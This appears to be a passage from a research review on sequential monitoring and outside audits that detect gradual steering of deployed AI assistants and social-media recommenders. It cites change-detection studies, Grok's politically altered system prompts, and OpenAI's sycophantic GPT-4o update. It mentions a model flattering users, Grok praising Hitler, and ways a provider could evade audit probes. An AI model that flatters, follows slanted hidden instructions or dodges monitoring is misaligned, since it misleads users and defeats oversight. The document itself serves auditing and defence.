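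Şenol calculates that a single check of 20 yes-or-no results, with a normal success rate of 80%, can reliably detect only drops of about 24 points or more. Pooling six conversations lowers this minimum to 10 points, and pooling eighteen lowers it to 5. The detectors check repeatedly, so they need stricter thresholds. In simulations, the success rate in a single conversation had to fall by about 50 points before they detected the change 80% of the time. A monitor of one user's conversation could not detect a five-point rise in mentions of group A, so the company has to combine conversations from many users.

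*Certified Adaptive Refresh* describes a similar problem with transferring thresholds. It tested a system that is meant to leave the correct answer off its shortlist at most 10% of the time. When a smaller model replaced the original and the threshold stayed the same, the miss rate rose to 16.4%. Calibrating the new model on fresh data lowered the rate to 9.9%.

Recalibrating on a new version is risky for an auditor looking for steering, because that version may already be steered. It seems better to re-estimate only how much the scores vary from day to day and keep comparing their average with the original baseline.

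### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested a sequential monitor on a language model that someone gradually steers toward a sponsor or a political position. The closest experiment is the simulation by Helm and colleagues, in which agents defected at different speeds, but those agents repeated a planted phrase and did not promote anything.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Suppose a sponsor's system prompt makes a travel assistant name group A in 70% of its answers instead of 20%. If researchers use that prompt for 10% of the questions, the overall share is 25%. They can then use the prompt for slightly more questions each day, producing a gradual increase whose true size they know at every point.

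Experiments should test several speeds of manipulation, because the theory predicts a different delay for each. The table uses the first-order formulas from earlier, with 1,000 probes a day and one false alarm per million probes. The predictions probably overestimate the delays.

| Time for the share to rise from 20% to 25% | Predicted day of the alarm | Share on that day |
|---|---|---|
| No time (sudden change) | 2 | 25% |
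| 10 days | 8 | 24% |
| 100 days | 38 | 21.9% |
| 1,000 days | 175 | 20.9% |

The researchers would choose the monitored feature and threshold on one model, publish both, and then test them on models not used for tuning. Changing the threshold after seeing those results would invalidate the test. They should also confirm beforehand that the monitor can raise an alarm. In Şenol's study, a coding mistake prevented one detector from ever doing so.

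Many of the streams should contain no steering. With 12 unchanged streams and no alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 unchanged streams without an alarm. Other streams should contain an innocent ramp, such as one caused by adding good new hotels to the pages the assistant searches. A monitor of group A's share should raise an alarm for these too, and the researchers could then measure how often the follow-up tests clear the assistant.

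Researchers could save money by collecting one large pool of normal answers and one of sponsored answers, then building every stream by drawing from the two. But drawing at random removes the dependence that often exists between real answers. Xie adds that behaviour may keep changing after the change point instead of settling into a new pattern. At least some streams should therefore come from an assistant that answers day by day with access to live search results.

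Mixing two prompts also produces a few heavily steered answers among many normal ones, whereas training a weak preference into the model would shift every answer slightly. Counting hotel names would not distinguish the two cases if the overall share were the same, but a judge that looks for blatant promotion might catch only the mixture. The researchers could test both cases by also training versions of the model with increasingly strong preferences, similar to how Richter and colleagues saved their model at ten stages.

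A political version would be harder, because researchers would need to score each answer's stance. Random errors in that score may not matter much. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to their toxicity scores, the test needed more samples but eventually detected changed models just as often. A judge with the same political slant as the steered assistant would be a more serious problem, since it might rate slanted answers as neutral.

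## Repeated measurement of deployed assistants

Several groups have measured deployed models repeatedly. Some check whether the model has changed. Others ask an assistant the same questions on different dates and compare the answers.

### Has the model changed at all?

Software developers usually use a model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests. The company that runs the model can replace it, compress it or move it to other hardware without telling the developers. An outsider can only look for signs of these changes in the model's output.

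The cheapest way to detect a change in a deployed model is to track the probabilities behind its first token. A model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these log probabilities. Further training usually changes all of a model's internal numbers slightly, so it shifts the probabilities even for a meaningless prompt. In tests on models that the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year, versus $146 and $332 for two methods that compare longer texts or test scores.

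The researchers ran hourly checks for more than four months on 189 endpoints from 10 providers. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

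*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. At temperature zero, a model should always write its most probable token, and most prompts produce the same first token every time. For some prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation decide which one appears. Even a very small change to the model can break the tie.

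To find such prompts, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those whose replies differed. They chose up to five per endpoint, collected 50 reference replies to each, and then collected three new replies to each every day. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

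A provider that wanted to hide a change could easily recognise a stream of single letters and keep the original model running just for those requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use questions that real people have asked a chatbot. Their test works only for open-weight models, because the auditor has to run a genuine copy:

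- Send a question once to the API and 100 times to the genuine copy.
- Score every answer by how predictable its words are to the genuine copy.
- Record where the API's answer ranks among the other 100, as a number from 0 to 1.
- Repeat this with 100 questions and test whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. Zhu and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider that sends only some of its requests to an altered model, and varied that share from 0% to 100%. Averaged over all shares, the test's detection rate was 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, but only 5% to 13% for a mild form of compression. Chance alone would give about 5%. A sponsor could also use a hidden system prompt, but an instruction to favour one hotel group would change the wording of most answers far less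 than an instruction to ignore safety rules.

Of these systems, only Stability Monitor adds up evidence over time. It sends an endpoint the same prompts every few hours, 800 requests in total, and converts the replies to embeddings (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*). It then measures whether replies from different dates lie further apart than replies from the same date, and calculates a p-value with a shuffling test similar to Kröger and Barkett's. The system turns the p-values into betting-style evidence and declares a change when the total passes a threshold.

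In controlled tests, the method detected a new model, a new version, different software or compression at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which makes replies slightly less varied, took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect. Because every p-value depends on the same baseline replies, an unusual baseline would tend to make all the p-values low, and evidence could build up although nothing had changed. Leshin and colleagues saw no such false alarms in their short tests but do not give a mean time to false alarm.

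### Would they notice slow movement?

The answer depends mostly on what each method compares the new replies with.

| Method | Requests per check | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | The previous day |
| Tied prompts | 15 | A fixed sample |
| Rank test | 100 | A genuine copy of the model |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | A fixed sample, replaced after each alarm |

For log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues compare the latest 24 hourly replies with the 24 before them. They calculate the absolute change in each token's average log probability, then average these changes across tokens. They report a change only if the result is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average, which covers about four days.

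This rule would miss almost all slow movement. If every tracked log probability moved by 0.1 a day, neighbouring days would differ by about 0.1 plus noise, far below the limit of 1.0. After 30 days the log probabilities would have moved by 3, which is a factor of 20 in the probabilities themselves. Removing the limit would help only for the first few days, because after that the recent average would include the steady difference. The rule can also miss small sudden changes. For example, a jump from 20% to 25% raises the log probability by only 0.22.

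The researchers had good reason to be strict, since they had no list of true changes to check their alarms against. They name CUSUM as an alternative they have not explored. An auditor could apply it to the same recordings, with the first month as a fixed baseline, without paying more API fees.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how much the choice of comparison matters, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. They mixed texts from two OpenAI models and replaced the older model's texts with the newer one's in equal steps until none were left. After each step, they tested whether text lengths differed between the new mixture and the one before it. With 22,000 texts per mixture, the test detected every 3% step, 84% of the 2% steps and none of the 1% steps.

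An auditor who compared each mixture only with the previous one could therefore have missed one model completely replacing another over a hundred steps, but would probably have noticed the change after about three steps by comparing each mixture with the first. The drop from 84% to zero is likely sharper than it would be in a real audit, because neighbouring mixtures seem to have shared most of their texts, which removes much of the random variation.

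The tied prompts have a fixed reference, and a tie can break after a very small change, so they should detect slow drift early. But once a tie has broken, the prompt gives little information about further drift. The auditor then has to find new tied prompts, which use the changed model as their reference.

The rank test has the best baseline, because the auditor's own copy of the model never changes. If the API runs the same model, the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the auditor knows what distribution to expect without months of measurement. Zhu and colleagues tested 100 ranks at a time, but an auditor could feed each rank into a CUSUM or a betting test as it arrives. That would make a strong monitor for a travel assistant built on an open-weight model. It would not work for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because outsiders can't download the models behind them.

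Stability Monitor can accumulate evidence of a slow drift in a closed model until it raises an alarm. It then adopts the latest replies as its new baseline, so the auditor should also keep the original replies. The method also needs a fairly stable endpoint. In November 2025, almost every check of Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra produced an alarm, so gradual manipulation there would have gone unnoticed among the alarms. Checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, produced none.

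### Direction, motive and changes outside the model

An alarm from one of these detectors does not show which way the answers have moved, and even a feature with a clear direction, such as sentiment, can mislead an auditor about the cause. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews under each of three system prompts. One was neutral, and the other two told the model to ignore a statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" or the "brightest and happiest" model ever. Individual reviews looked normal, but a sentiment test easily distinguished both sets from the neutral one. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment fell from 0.58 with the neutral prompt to 0.42 with the sad statement and 0.48 with the happy one, so an auditor would have guessed the wrong instruction for the happy set.

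The motive for a change is even harder to determine. When Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company said that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X. A change detector would have recorded all three in the same way, although Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

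These detectors also query the API, which leaves out what a consumer app adds to the model, such as its own system prompt, memories, search results and advertisements. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put shopping questions to ChatGPT's website and sent the same questions to OpenAI's API less than a second after capturing the website's answer. On average, only 12% of the websites cited in either answer appeared in both, and the figure for Gemini was 15%. Different models may explain part of the gap, since ChatGPT's website does not show which one is answering. Either way, a stable API is weak evidence that the assistant people use has stayed the same.

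Cheap detectors are still useful as triggers. An auditor of the travel assistant could run one every hour and send an extra batch of hotel questions whenever it raised an alarm. The auditor could also look for a software update on the date of the alarm. The auditor would still have to ask the regular hotel questions, because a new system prompt in the app or a planted web page might never trigger the detector.

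### Grok in the summer of 2025

The direction and motive of the change were unusually clear in the Grok case. WUSF (2025), a Florida radio station, reports that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates".

The New York Times then tested how far the changes went. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a given date between May and July. The main result, as quoted by FlowingData, a website about statistics and graphics, was that by July 11 the answers to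 more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

A single average over all 41 questions would therefore have hidden much of the movement. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each of these 36 answers had been equally likely to move either way, at least 22 would have moved right about 12% of the time. The movement is clearer by topic than in the total, so an auditor should chart economic and social questions separately.

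The changes were sudden, and xAI reversed some of them within days. On July 6 it told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. It withdrew that instruction after Grok praised Hitler. On July 11 it told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on July 15 it restored the earlier wording. An auditor who checked once a month could have seen only one of these versions.

The Times reconstructed all this afterwards and did not run a sequential monitor, which could have worked quickly. If a changed prompt raises the share of right-leaning answers to a question from 10% to 90%, a CUSUM for that question needs eight or nine answers to detect the change. Asking all 41 questions that many times takes about 360 probes, less than half a day's worth in the hotel example. Smaller shifts would take longer to detect.

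A monitor would also have had to probe Grok on X. The Decoder notes that the business version, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so a monitor that used it would have missed the whole episode. The Times's reporters replayed old prompts on the model available when they ran the test, so they measured the effect of the prompts alone and could not detect changes that xAI had made through training.

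### Two versions of Grok with different treatment of users

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes a change that is harder to detect because it affected only some users. In a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations and six AI systems, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk and then asked about a topic such as abortion. Timoneda also found that, on abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while the later Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives.

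Timoneda writes that the newer version leans significantly more conservative, but also says its average position stayed flat, so it is unclear how far the overall average moved. The change in treatment is more useful to an auditor. Suppose the travel assistant names hotel group A in 20% of its answers to all users, then switches to 25% for well-off users and 15% for others. If half the probes mention a high income, the overall share stays at 20% and a single chart shows no change. With a separate chart for each group, the auditor would detect the change after about 2,100 probes, or two days.

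A monitor should also chart refusals. On abortion, Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with other users. A monitor that scored only answers with a clear position would have missed that difference.

Timoneda compared only two versions and so could not tell whether the change came all at once or over several updates. Timoneda did not run a sequential monitor, but the scripted conversations would suit one because an auditor could repeat them daily with new random identities.

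### Gradual drift and steps that look gradual

The best evidence of gradual drift in deployed models comes from the 2024 US election season, when Cen and colleagues questioned twelve models almost every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports that they found both gradual drift and abrupt steps, some of which coincided with known updates while others had no explanation. Vasilyev also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions weekly for 36 weeks. The answers drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged, and the shifts often coincided with new releases.

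Vasilyev mentions no alarm rule in either study. Almost daily measurements of twelve models are close to what a CUSUM requires, so an auditor could test the methods on such data without asking the models new questions. News coverage changes a great deal during an election campaign, so the drift alone is not evidence of steering.

Vasilyev also ran a smaller study, asking five chatbot configurations from three companies to rate 40 actions by US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). Each configuration rated the actions twice a day through an ordinary chat interface from September 13 to October 12, 2026. For all but Mistral's chatbot, ratings given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than ratings given one day apart.

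The order of the list seems to have mattered at least as much. Vasilyev shuffled the list every day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. Ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than ratings from the same day, most likely because of the new order. An auditor who asks about several hotels in one message should either keep their order fixed or shuffle it for every message, so that one day's order cannot shift all of that day's results.

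The study also caught three changes in the services themselves:

- Mistral moved the account to a new interface on day 15. The chatbot's stated confidence fell from about 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, and its comments became about three times as long.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later cutoff date for its knowledge than usual. On those days it wrote longer comments and rated a separate list of proposed reforms as less beneficial.
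- On five days in the week before Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5 became more neutral. At one setting, the share of zero ratings was 8%, compared with 0.3% on the other days before the release. Nobody outside the company knows why.

All three changes were sudden, but one of them looked gradual in a common type of graph. Vasilyev plotted the average difference between two days' ratings against the number of days between them, and Mistral's line climbed steadily because days further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the switch. The switch falls between 3% of the pairs of days that are one day apart, 50% of those ten days apart and all of those sixteen days apart. To distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one, an auditor has to look at the daily values.

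Vasilyev found the changes afterwards and did not run a sequential monitor. Mistral's average confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it, so a simple daily chart would probably have raised an alarm within a day or two. The Opus episode began on the third day of the study, when a monitor would have had only two days of baseline data, and ended a week later. Auditors therefore need to start monitoring well before they expect a change.

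Three changes across four products in a month would be about nine a year for each product, ten times the rate Chauvin and colleagues found for API endpoints. Three events are too few for a reliable estimate, and the two studies used very different methods. Still, an auditor of a consumer chatbot should probably expect alarms from harmless changes every month or two.

### What companies overlook in their own systems

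A company can see far more than an outsider, but that helps only if it measures the right thing. GPT-4o became sycophantic suddenly, with an update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began to withdraw within days, after users complained about its flattery. OpenAI wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

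A sequential monitor of user approval would not have helped, and might even have recorded an improvement, because many people like agreement. Approval also failed to reveal manipulation in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, where some participants called a manipulative advisor helpful. A better measure would be how often the model agrees with users' false statements. OpenAI could have tracked this by asking the model the same few hundred questions before and after each update. A change large enough for the public to notice in a weekend should show up quickly.

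Faults that affect only some requests can last longer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although nobody was trying to hide them and they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A developer who applies a new system prompt to a small share of conversations produces a similar pattern, and outsiders have much less data than Anthropic had.

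### A possible baseline for shopping advice

The audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues is the closest thing to a public baseline for commercial steering. In September 2026 they collected 117 real questions about what product to buy and sent each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini, the OpenAI and Google APIs, and Google Search, which shows an AI-written overview above some results. They used new browser sessions without accounts, so no user's history could affect the chatbots' answers.

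The recommendations varied widely between repeats of the same question. The researchers measured overlap as the number of products in both answers divided by the number in either.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Google's AI overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeats | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| States a personal preference | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. An auditor could avoid this problem by counting brands. The variation is also useful, because repeating a question yields new information.

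The audit covers one point in time, so it cannot show whether anything has changed, suddenly or gradually. A second round of the same size would detect only large changes. Each chatbot received 351 requests, so for a brand that appears in 20% of the answers, the standard error is about 2 points. The difference between two rounds would have to reach about 9 points to be three standard errors from zero, so a rise from 20% to 25% would go unnoticed.

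Detecting that rise would take daily measurement on the scale of the hotel example, through the website instead of the API. This should be technically possible, since the researchers have already automated the process and collected 2,528 real requests for commercial advice, including some about services and software. It would be best to start soon, because OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and the researchers collected their baseline answers from the Netherlands the following month. If the advertisements influence what ChatGPT recommends, those answers may already include some of the effect.

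## Audits of deployed recommender systems

X ranks posts, TikTok picks videos and Amazon orders search results. Each company could gain by biasing these choices, for example toward its owner's posts or its own products. Researchers have looked for such bias for years, under the same limits as an outside auditor of an AI assistant. They can't see the ranking system, they don't know when it changes, and any single recommendation may be reasonable.

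### What each design holds constant

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. They decide whom each account follows and what it watches, so differences between groups of accounts don't come from the habits of real users. But the supply of posts can still change, and a platform may treat new or automated accounts differently from ordinary ones.

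A second design uses public counts of views, likes and reposts. Researchers follow the account they suspect and a set of comparison accounts, because a busy news week should raise the counts for all of them. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) shows why the comparison is necessary. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, retweets of a group of contentious users rose by 70%. Retweets of the comparison accounts rose by 28%, so the contentious users gained about 33% relative to them.

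Researchers can also compare two feeds for the same person. X has an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in the order they appeared. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) counts how many more posts by each author appeared in users' algorithmic feeds than in their chronological ones. Elon Musk had the largest surplus by a wide margin. This comparison holds the user and the news constant, but it provides no baseline for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, because the chronological feed leaves them out.

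The best way to compare feeds is to assign people to them at random. Gauthier and colleagues did this with 4,965 X users for seven weeks in 2023. According to Graham, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, the algorithmic feed contained 2.9 percentage points more right-leaning content. Users who switched to it became 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour. So a tilt smaller than the five points in the hotel example can affect what people think.

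### A boost with some inside evidence

Auditors rarely learn whether an alarm was right, but an episode at Twitter in February 2023 came close to confirming one. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes a report by the news site Platformer that 80 engineers had worked on Twitter's algorithm after a Super Bowl post by President Biden outperformed Musk's. Musk denied having boosted his own posts, but posted a picture that seemed to confirm that he had.

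*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) compares the views of Musk's posts with their level in the first week of February. From February 13 to 16, the running average reached four standard deviations above that level. Biden's account, the benchmark, showed no such rise. Musk's posts also got more likes and replies, but viewers were no more likely to react to them. If the posts had spread because people found them more interesting, that likelihood would probably have risen too.

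A fixed baseline and one comparison account were therefore enough to detect this boost from outside. But the boost was large and sudden, and an auditor who collected data only once a week could have missed most of it.

### The break of July 2024

Of these audits, a working paper on X by Graham and Andrejevic (2024) comes closest to change-point detection. They collected engagement data for Musk and other prominent political accounts from January 1 to October 25, 2024. According to Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, they applied a CUSUM to each measure of engagement to find the date it shifted. The break fell around July 13, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. They then compared Musk's gain after that date with the other accounts' gain.

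Page's CUSUM raises alarms as data arrive, but another version dates a break after the data have been collected. The researcher usually averages the whole series, subtracts that average from every observation and keeps a running total of the differences. Suppose the travel assistant names hotel group A 200 times a day for 60 days and 250 times a day for the next 40. The overall average is 220. The running total falls by 20 a day until it reaches −1,200 on day 60, then rises by 30 a day and ends at zero, so its lowest point marks the break.

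Every series has a lowest or highest point, even if nothing has changed, so the researcher also needs to test whether that point is extreme enough to indicate a change. For independent observations, the researcher divides its size by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a daily count and n is the number of days. A result above 1.36 is significant at the 5% level. Here the result is about 1,200/(13 × 10), or 9.2.

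The method gives a single date for a change, even when the change is gradual. On the original ramp from 20% to 25% over 100 days, it would date the change to about day 50, when the share crosses its overall average, although the steering began on day 0.

Engagement rose much more for Musk's posts than for the comparison accounts. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two growth factors.

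| | Musk's posts | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Graham and Andrejevic also estimated that Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million more views each than the other accounts' posts did. Part of that difference arises because Musk started with about 4.4 million more views per post, and the same percentage growth adds more views to a larger base. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if his views had also grown by 57%, his gain would have exceeded theirs by about 2.5 million views per post. The remaining difference of about 3.9 million is still large.

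In a second analysis, they compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. This time the CUSUM dated the break to July 14 for all types of engagement. The Republican-leaning accounts had more views before that date and gained about 950,000 more afterwards. Retweets showed no significant partisan difference. Iyer suggests that Musk's surge could have carried over to accounts with similar political views.

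### Two events on one day

Musk endorsed Trump shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. The shooting is a severe confounder because it happened at about the same time as the endorsement and could also explain the change. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blog post about the working paper, objects that the paper never mentions the shooting, though Graham and Andrejevic do mention it in their article for general readers.

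According to *Sympathy over Polarization* (2025), the assassination attempt on Trump became the dominant topic in a collection of political posts, and posts about controversies surrounding him declined. Trump then announced J.D. Vance as his running mate on July 15, and Biden left the race six days later. Graham and Andrejevic's "after" period covers the last months of a presidential campaign, when one would expect more engagement with every political account.

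The comparison accounts show that Musk's view counts didn't grow only because of this general surge. But the news may still have made people more interested in Musk in particular, and the comparison can't exclude that. Unlike Bernie Sanders or Tucker Carlson, he had just become the most famous supporter of a candidate who had survived a shooting.

HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet, tracked the followers of several German politicians on X. Most gained followers steadily, but Alice Weidel of the far-right AfD had two sharp jumps. The first came around December 20, when Musk wrote that only the AfD could save Germany. A monitor that compared her account with the others would have raised an alarm, but a post from an account with 200 million followers could explain the jump without any change to the algorithm.

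The groups in the second analysis were also poorly matched. Pixel Envy points out that the Democratic-leaning accounts all belonged to politicians, while the Republican-leaning ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. An assassination attempt may well affect commentators and politicians differently.

The likes provide a little more evidence. Likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the comparison accounts, so Musk's extra views came with relatively few extra reactions. This is roughly what we would expect if X had shown Musk's posts to people less interested in them, as in February 2023. But a famous endorsement could also attract curious people who view a post without liking it. The break and Musk's larger gain both seem real, but it remains unclear whether anyone changed the algorithm.

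X's published code doesn't settle the matter, because the public version had not changed since July 2023 when Pixel Envy looked. Artificial accounts already running in early July could have helped, because their interests would have stayed the same while the public's changed. But they would still have been exposed to the many new posts about Trump.

### The outage on TikTok

A group of mostly US investors took over TikTok's American operations on January 22, 2026. Within days, users complained that they could not post criticism of Trump or of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, or that such posts got no views. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), researchers from New York University and elsewhere counted public posts that contained particular keywords.

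TikTok posts about ICE fell to almost zero on January 25, as did posts about Alex Pretti and Renee Good, whose shootings had led to protests in Minneapolis. Posts that mentioned "recipe" or "oscar" fell just as far that morning, and all of them recovered about a day later. Total views followed the same pattern. This matches TikTok's explanation, a server outage, and a severe winter storm had cut power in parts of the eastern United States that weekend. An auditor who tracked only the keywords about ICE and the shootings would have raised an alarm three days after the takeover, without seeing that unrelated posts had fallen too.

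The unrelated topics are a more informative comparison on TikTok than the other accounts were on X. A censor has no reason to block recipes, while an outage blocks everything, and the TikTok keywords all fell together, as they would in an outage. On X, all the accounts rose but Musk's rose more, so the general rise did not fully explain his.

The researchers say they can't rule out that TikTok's recommender changed. Their keywords can't separate posts supporting ICE from posts criticizing it, so a rise in supportive posts could have hidden a drop in critical ones. They also could not see which videos TikTok recommended to individual users. Their longest series ends on January 29, a week after the deal, which is too soon to reveal a gradual change.

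They also describe how false alarms, besides taking time to investigate, can weaken a company's incentive to avoid favouritism. If the public accuses the company whether or not it is guilty, it has less to lose by becoming guilty. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend". An auditor who publishes every alarm about an assistant could likewise weaken the incentive to keep it honest.

### Half a million measurements from 67 accounts

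Collecting more data does not necessarily make an audit's findings more reliable. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour from April 3 to 28, 2026, from 67 accounts on opposite sides of debates about immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Using all the hourly measurements, they found a difference in views per follower between the two sides of the Israel and Palestine debate, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but the difference disappeared when they used one figure per account.

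A video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as at two o'clock, and the correlation between measurements of the same video was 0.98. With m = 180 measurements per video, the formula for repeated questions in the hotel example, 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, gives about 176. The 173,050 relevant measurements therefore carried about as much information as 960 independent ones. They covered 960 videos, which came from only a few dozen accounts.

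Ibrahim and Girmay then shuffled the political labels among the accounts, so any difference between the sides was due to chance. The test on hourly data still found a significant difference 95% of the time. The test on accounts did so 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to any suppression. The typical pro-Palestinian account posted mostly in Arabic and had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, and having more followers lowers views per follower. Pro-Israeli videos were typically 128 hours old at the first measurement, compared with less than an hour for pro-Palestinian ones.

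The audit covered so few accounts that it could rule out only fairly large effects. The data are still consistent with a random account from the establishment side having greater reach than a random account from the other side 70% of the time. Because the measurements began in April, they can't show whether the January takeover changed anything.

The same mistake is easy to make with an assistant that remembers its users. Suppose an auditor sends 50 questions a day from each of 20 accounts, and the correlation between answers to the same account is 0.1. The 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. Stable differences between accounts cancel out when comparing one month with the next if the auditor keeps the same accounts for months, but not if the auditor opens new ones every week.

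### Levels and slow movements

Many audits measure how far a platform leans over a whole period. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 sock-puppet accounts on X for about six weeks around the 2024 US election. Four groups of thirty followed left-leaning accounts, right-leaning accounts, a balanced mix, or nobody. The researchers collected each account's feed four times a day, gathering 9.79 million posts in total.

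For the accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure among the twenty most recommended authors, and left-leaning authors received 13%. The balanced accounts got a roughly even mix. Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as the baseline for the partisan ones, since a chronological feed has no posts from strangers to compare with. None of the accounts liked or clicked on anything, which kept them comparable but made them unlike most users.

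The results cover the six weeks as a whole, so they don't show when the lean began. Right-leaning authors may simply have been more popular on X by then. Data collected four times a day would still suit a sequential monitor well.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to account for popularity. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up new TikTok accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from one party's side. They then watched whatever TikTok recommended for six days. In 323 usable runs with more than 280,000 recommendations, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts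 did.

To test whether popular videos explained this, the researchers simulated feeds in which a video's chance of appearing depended on its likes, shares, followers or other measures of engagement. None of the 48 versions produced as strong a Republican lean as the real feeds, and most leaned Democratic. An auditor of the travel assistant could similarly draw hotels in proportion to their review scores or bookings and check how often group A comes up.

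The 2025 preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* also gives weekly averages. Both kinds of account received more content from their own side as the campaign went on, and the increase was larger for Republican accounts. Because the accounts were new each week, the increase can't come from TikTok learning an account's tastes over several weeks. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or people may have changed what they posted as the election approached. The researchers fitted straight lines to the averages, which would not distinguish a gradual increase from a sudden jump partway through.

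The series was also easily disrupted. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the team lost its Texas accounts for several weeks in late July and August, soon after the assassination attempt. Two of the Republican channels used to train the accounts disappeared partway through, and the team had to replace them, which can itself cause a break in the data. Of 567 runs, 244 failed to qualify, and TikTok's stricter detection of automated accounts ended the study on November 11.

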